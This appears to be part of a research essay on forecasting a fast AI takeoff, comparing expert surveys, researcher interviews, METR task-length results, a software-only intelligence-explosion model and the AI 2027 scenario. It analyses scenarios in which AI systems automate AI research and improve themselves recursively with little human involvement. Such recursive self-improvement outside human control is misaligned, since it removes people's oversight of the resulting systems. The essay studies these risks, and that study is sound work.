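The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A straight line between those two points gives about 30% by 2042, compared with 50% in the 2024 forecast. The table uses the surveys' 10% for *q* and, as an arbitrary alternative, 30%.

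| | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2042 has a 30% chance (2016 forecast) | 3% | 9% |
| HLMI by 2042 has a 50% chance (2024 forecast) | 5% | 15% |

Correcting the date by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042, raises the chance from 3% to 5%, while correcting *q* from 10% to 30% triples it. If HLMI is certain to arrive one day, the long-run chance of a fast takeoff is *q*, whatever the date. The milestone errors are evidence about dates, so they help a forecaster choose between the rows of this table. Choosing between the columns requires evidence about how AI progress changes when AI carries out the research.

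*q* may not be the same at every date, in which case the date HLMI arrives might tell us something about takeoff. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, the chance of HLMI by 2042 is 80% and the chance of a fast takeoff is 40%. If it isn't, those chances are 17.5% and 2.5%. These invented numbers average to the same 30% for HLMI by 2042 and the same 10% for *q*. But if HLMI did arrive by 2042, the chance that AI research is easy to automate would rise from 20% to 53%, and the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to about 23%.

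Early essays and translations are much weaker evidence than an early HLMI would be. If they were equally likely whether or not AI research is easy to automate, the chance of a fast takeoff would stay at 10%. If they were twice as likely when AI research is easy to automate, it would rise to 15%. The surveys don't show which is closer to the truth, but a factor much above two seems hard to justify because people, not AI systems, produced ChatGPT.

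### What researchers said in interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked directly about the missing link. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Their definition of an intelligence explosion was stricter than the surveys' in one respect, because it required the process to sustain itself without people.

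Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Yet in 16 of the interviews, interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth. The limit they mentioned most often was computing power, in 11 interviews, followed by data, in five.

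The interviewees expected AI to master tasks in almost the reverse of the surveys' order. Seventeen described AI systems becoming very good at programming, then at AI research. One researcher at a leading company said a model that is excellent at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The ESPAI respondents had forecast a gap of decades between AI writing simple code and AI doing the job of an AI researcher.

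Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the real bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones. One doctoral student argued that the value of research lies in a few exceptional ideas, that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them, and that models tend to learn what is typical. If so, AI systems could run most experiments and still depend on people to choose them.

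Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. To explain the difference, company staff said they had watched one objection after another turn out false, while academics said companies have investors to impress. Field and colleagues also heard that researchers who believe in this path tend to leave universities for companies, which partly explains the split.

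In 2016, 82% of the ESPAI respondents worked in academia, and the organisers of the 2024 survey think their sample includes too few people from the leading companies. The surveys' 10% is therefore mostly an academic view of takeoff. A sample with more company researchers would probably give a higher number, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

The interviews can't show what share of the field holds any of these views. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for authors who had written about recursive self-improvement and partly through recommendations, so people who had already thought about the subject were bound to be over-represented. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and the AI system Claude sorted the interviews into some of the categories.

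Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear opinion expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, the problem that the 2022 respondents had with GPT-4 will get worse, because academics will be forecasting from published systems without seeing the ones that matter for takeoff.

### Evidence from 2026

Progress on long software tasks is a rough guide to progress on the programming part of AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of this measure. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year,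 and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

Within three weeks of the survey's opening, the record had doubled and almost reached a level forecast for December. This repeats the pattern of the 2022 misses in a skill much closer to AI research than essay writing is. But it is one result, and a software task with a known solution tests carrying out an idea more than coming up with one.

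The same panel's forecasts for AGI stayed distant. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if they did. Superforecasters said 2047. The institute's definition covers only non-physical work and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. Both conditions make it easier to meet than the definition of HLMI, which the 2024 ESPAI respondents expected in 2042. The panel's date may be later because a majority must agree that AGI exists, or because its members are more cautious.

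The panel did not forecast takeoff in the same survey, but it answered a related question by assigning probabilities to levels of social impact that AI might reach by 2040. Experts gave 11% to the highest level, an impact comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. These figures are close to the surveys' 10%, but they concern the size of the change by a fixed year, while the ESPAI question concerns speed after an event with no fixed date.

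Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked from data on AI progress instead of opinions. His model describes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with computing power and the number of human researchers held fixed. More capable AI systems can speed up AI research by taking on a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient ones can do so by producing more research with the same computing power on the tasks they already do. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, and faster gains in one can't make up for slow gains in the other.

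Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion and that the rate of efficiency progress is borderline. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

This 49% is the chance that progress sustains its own acceleration, with no two-year deadline and no requirement that machines surpass people at every profession, so it does not contradict the surveys' 10%. The closest survey question is about the explosion argument, which the median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave about an even chance of being right. The agreement may be a coincidence, but the model does provide a quantity that someone could measure before HLMI arrives, which the surveys' conditional question does not. The model's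 result depends on recent trends continuing at levels of automation that nobody has yet observed.

Takeoff has meanwhile become a mainstream subject in the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The title is a conditional question, and co-authoring the paper is a sign of concern about an intelligence explosion rather than a forecast of one. People like these co-authors also rarely answer mass surveys.

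Researchers disagree about whether AI can already improve itself recursively. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 26.2% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. The poll is small, and its exact percentages deserve little trust. But respondents disagreed about whether such AI already existed, much as graders disagreed about whether the milestones had been met. The poll's definition required only a system that helps to build a better version of itself with little human involvement, and people can disagree about how much help and how little involvement are enough.

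### A forecast that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of an early takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion in 2027. Field and colleagues note that it has gained a following among AI researchers. When Kokotajlo and colleagues later compared the scenario with what had happened, they found that events had moved more slowly than it predicted.

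*AI 2027* was written by people who follow the newest systems closely and believe in the feedback loop, and its dates were still too early. The 2022 ESPAI respondents made the opposite error about language, with dates that were too late. Applying a general rule that forecasts of AI run late would have moved the dates in *AI 2027* in the wrong direction.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a timelines update that the project published in November 2026, whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After All" suggests that the forecasters had come to doubt 2027 and then returned to it, so a group with a detailed model of takeoff can still change its date in both directions within about a year and a half.

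These changes all concern when the explosion would begin. The authors already thought that automating AI research would probably lead to one, and neither the slow start nor the return to 2027 tests that belief. If 2027 ends without an explosion, the date will have been wrong, but it still won't be possible to score the surveys' 10%, because it applies only from HLMI onwards. If an explosion does begin in 2027, it will almost certainly begin in AI research while robots are still unable to do many jobs, so the period covered by the ESPAI question will start too late.
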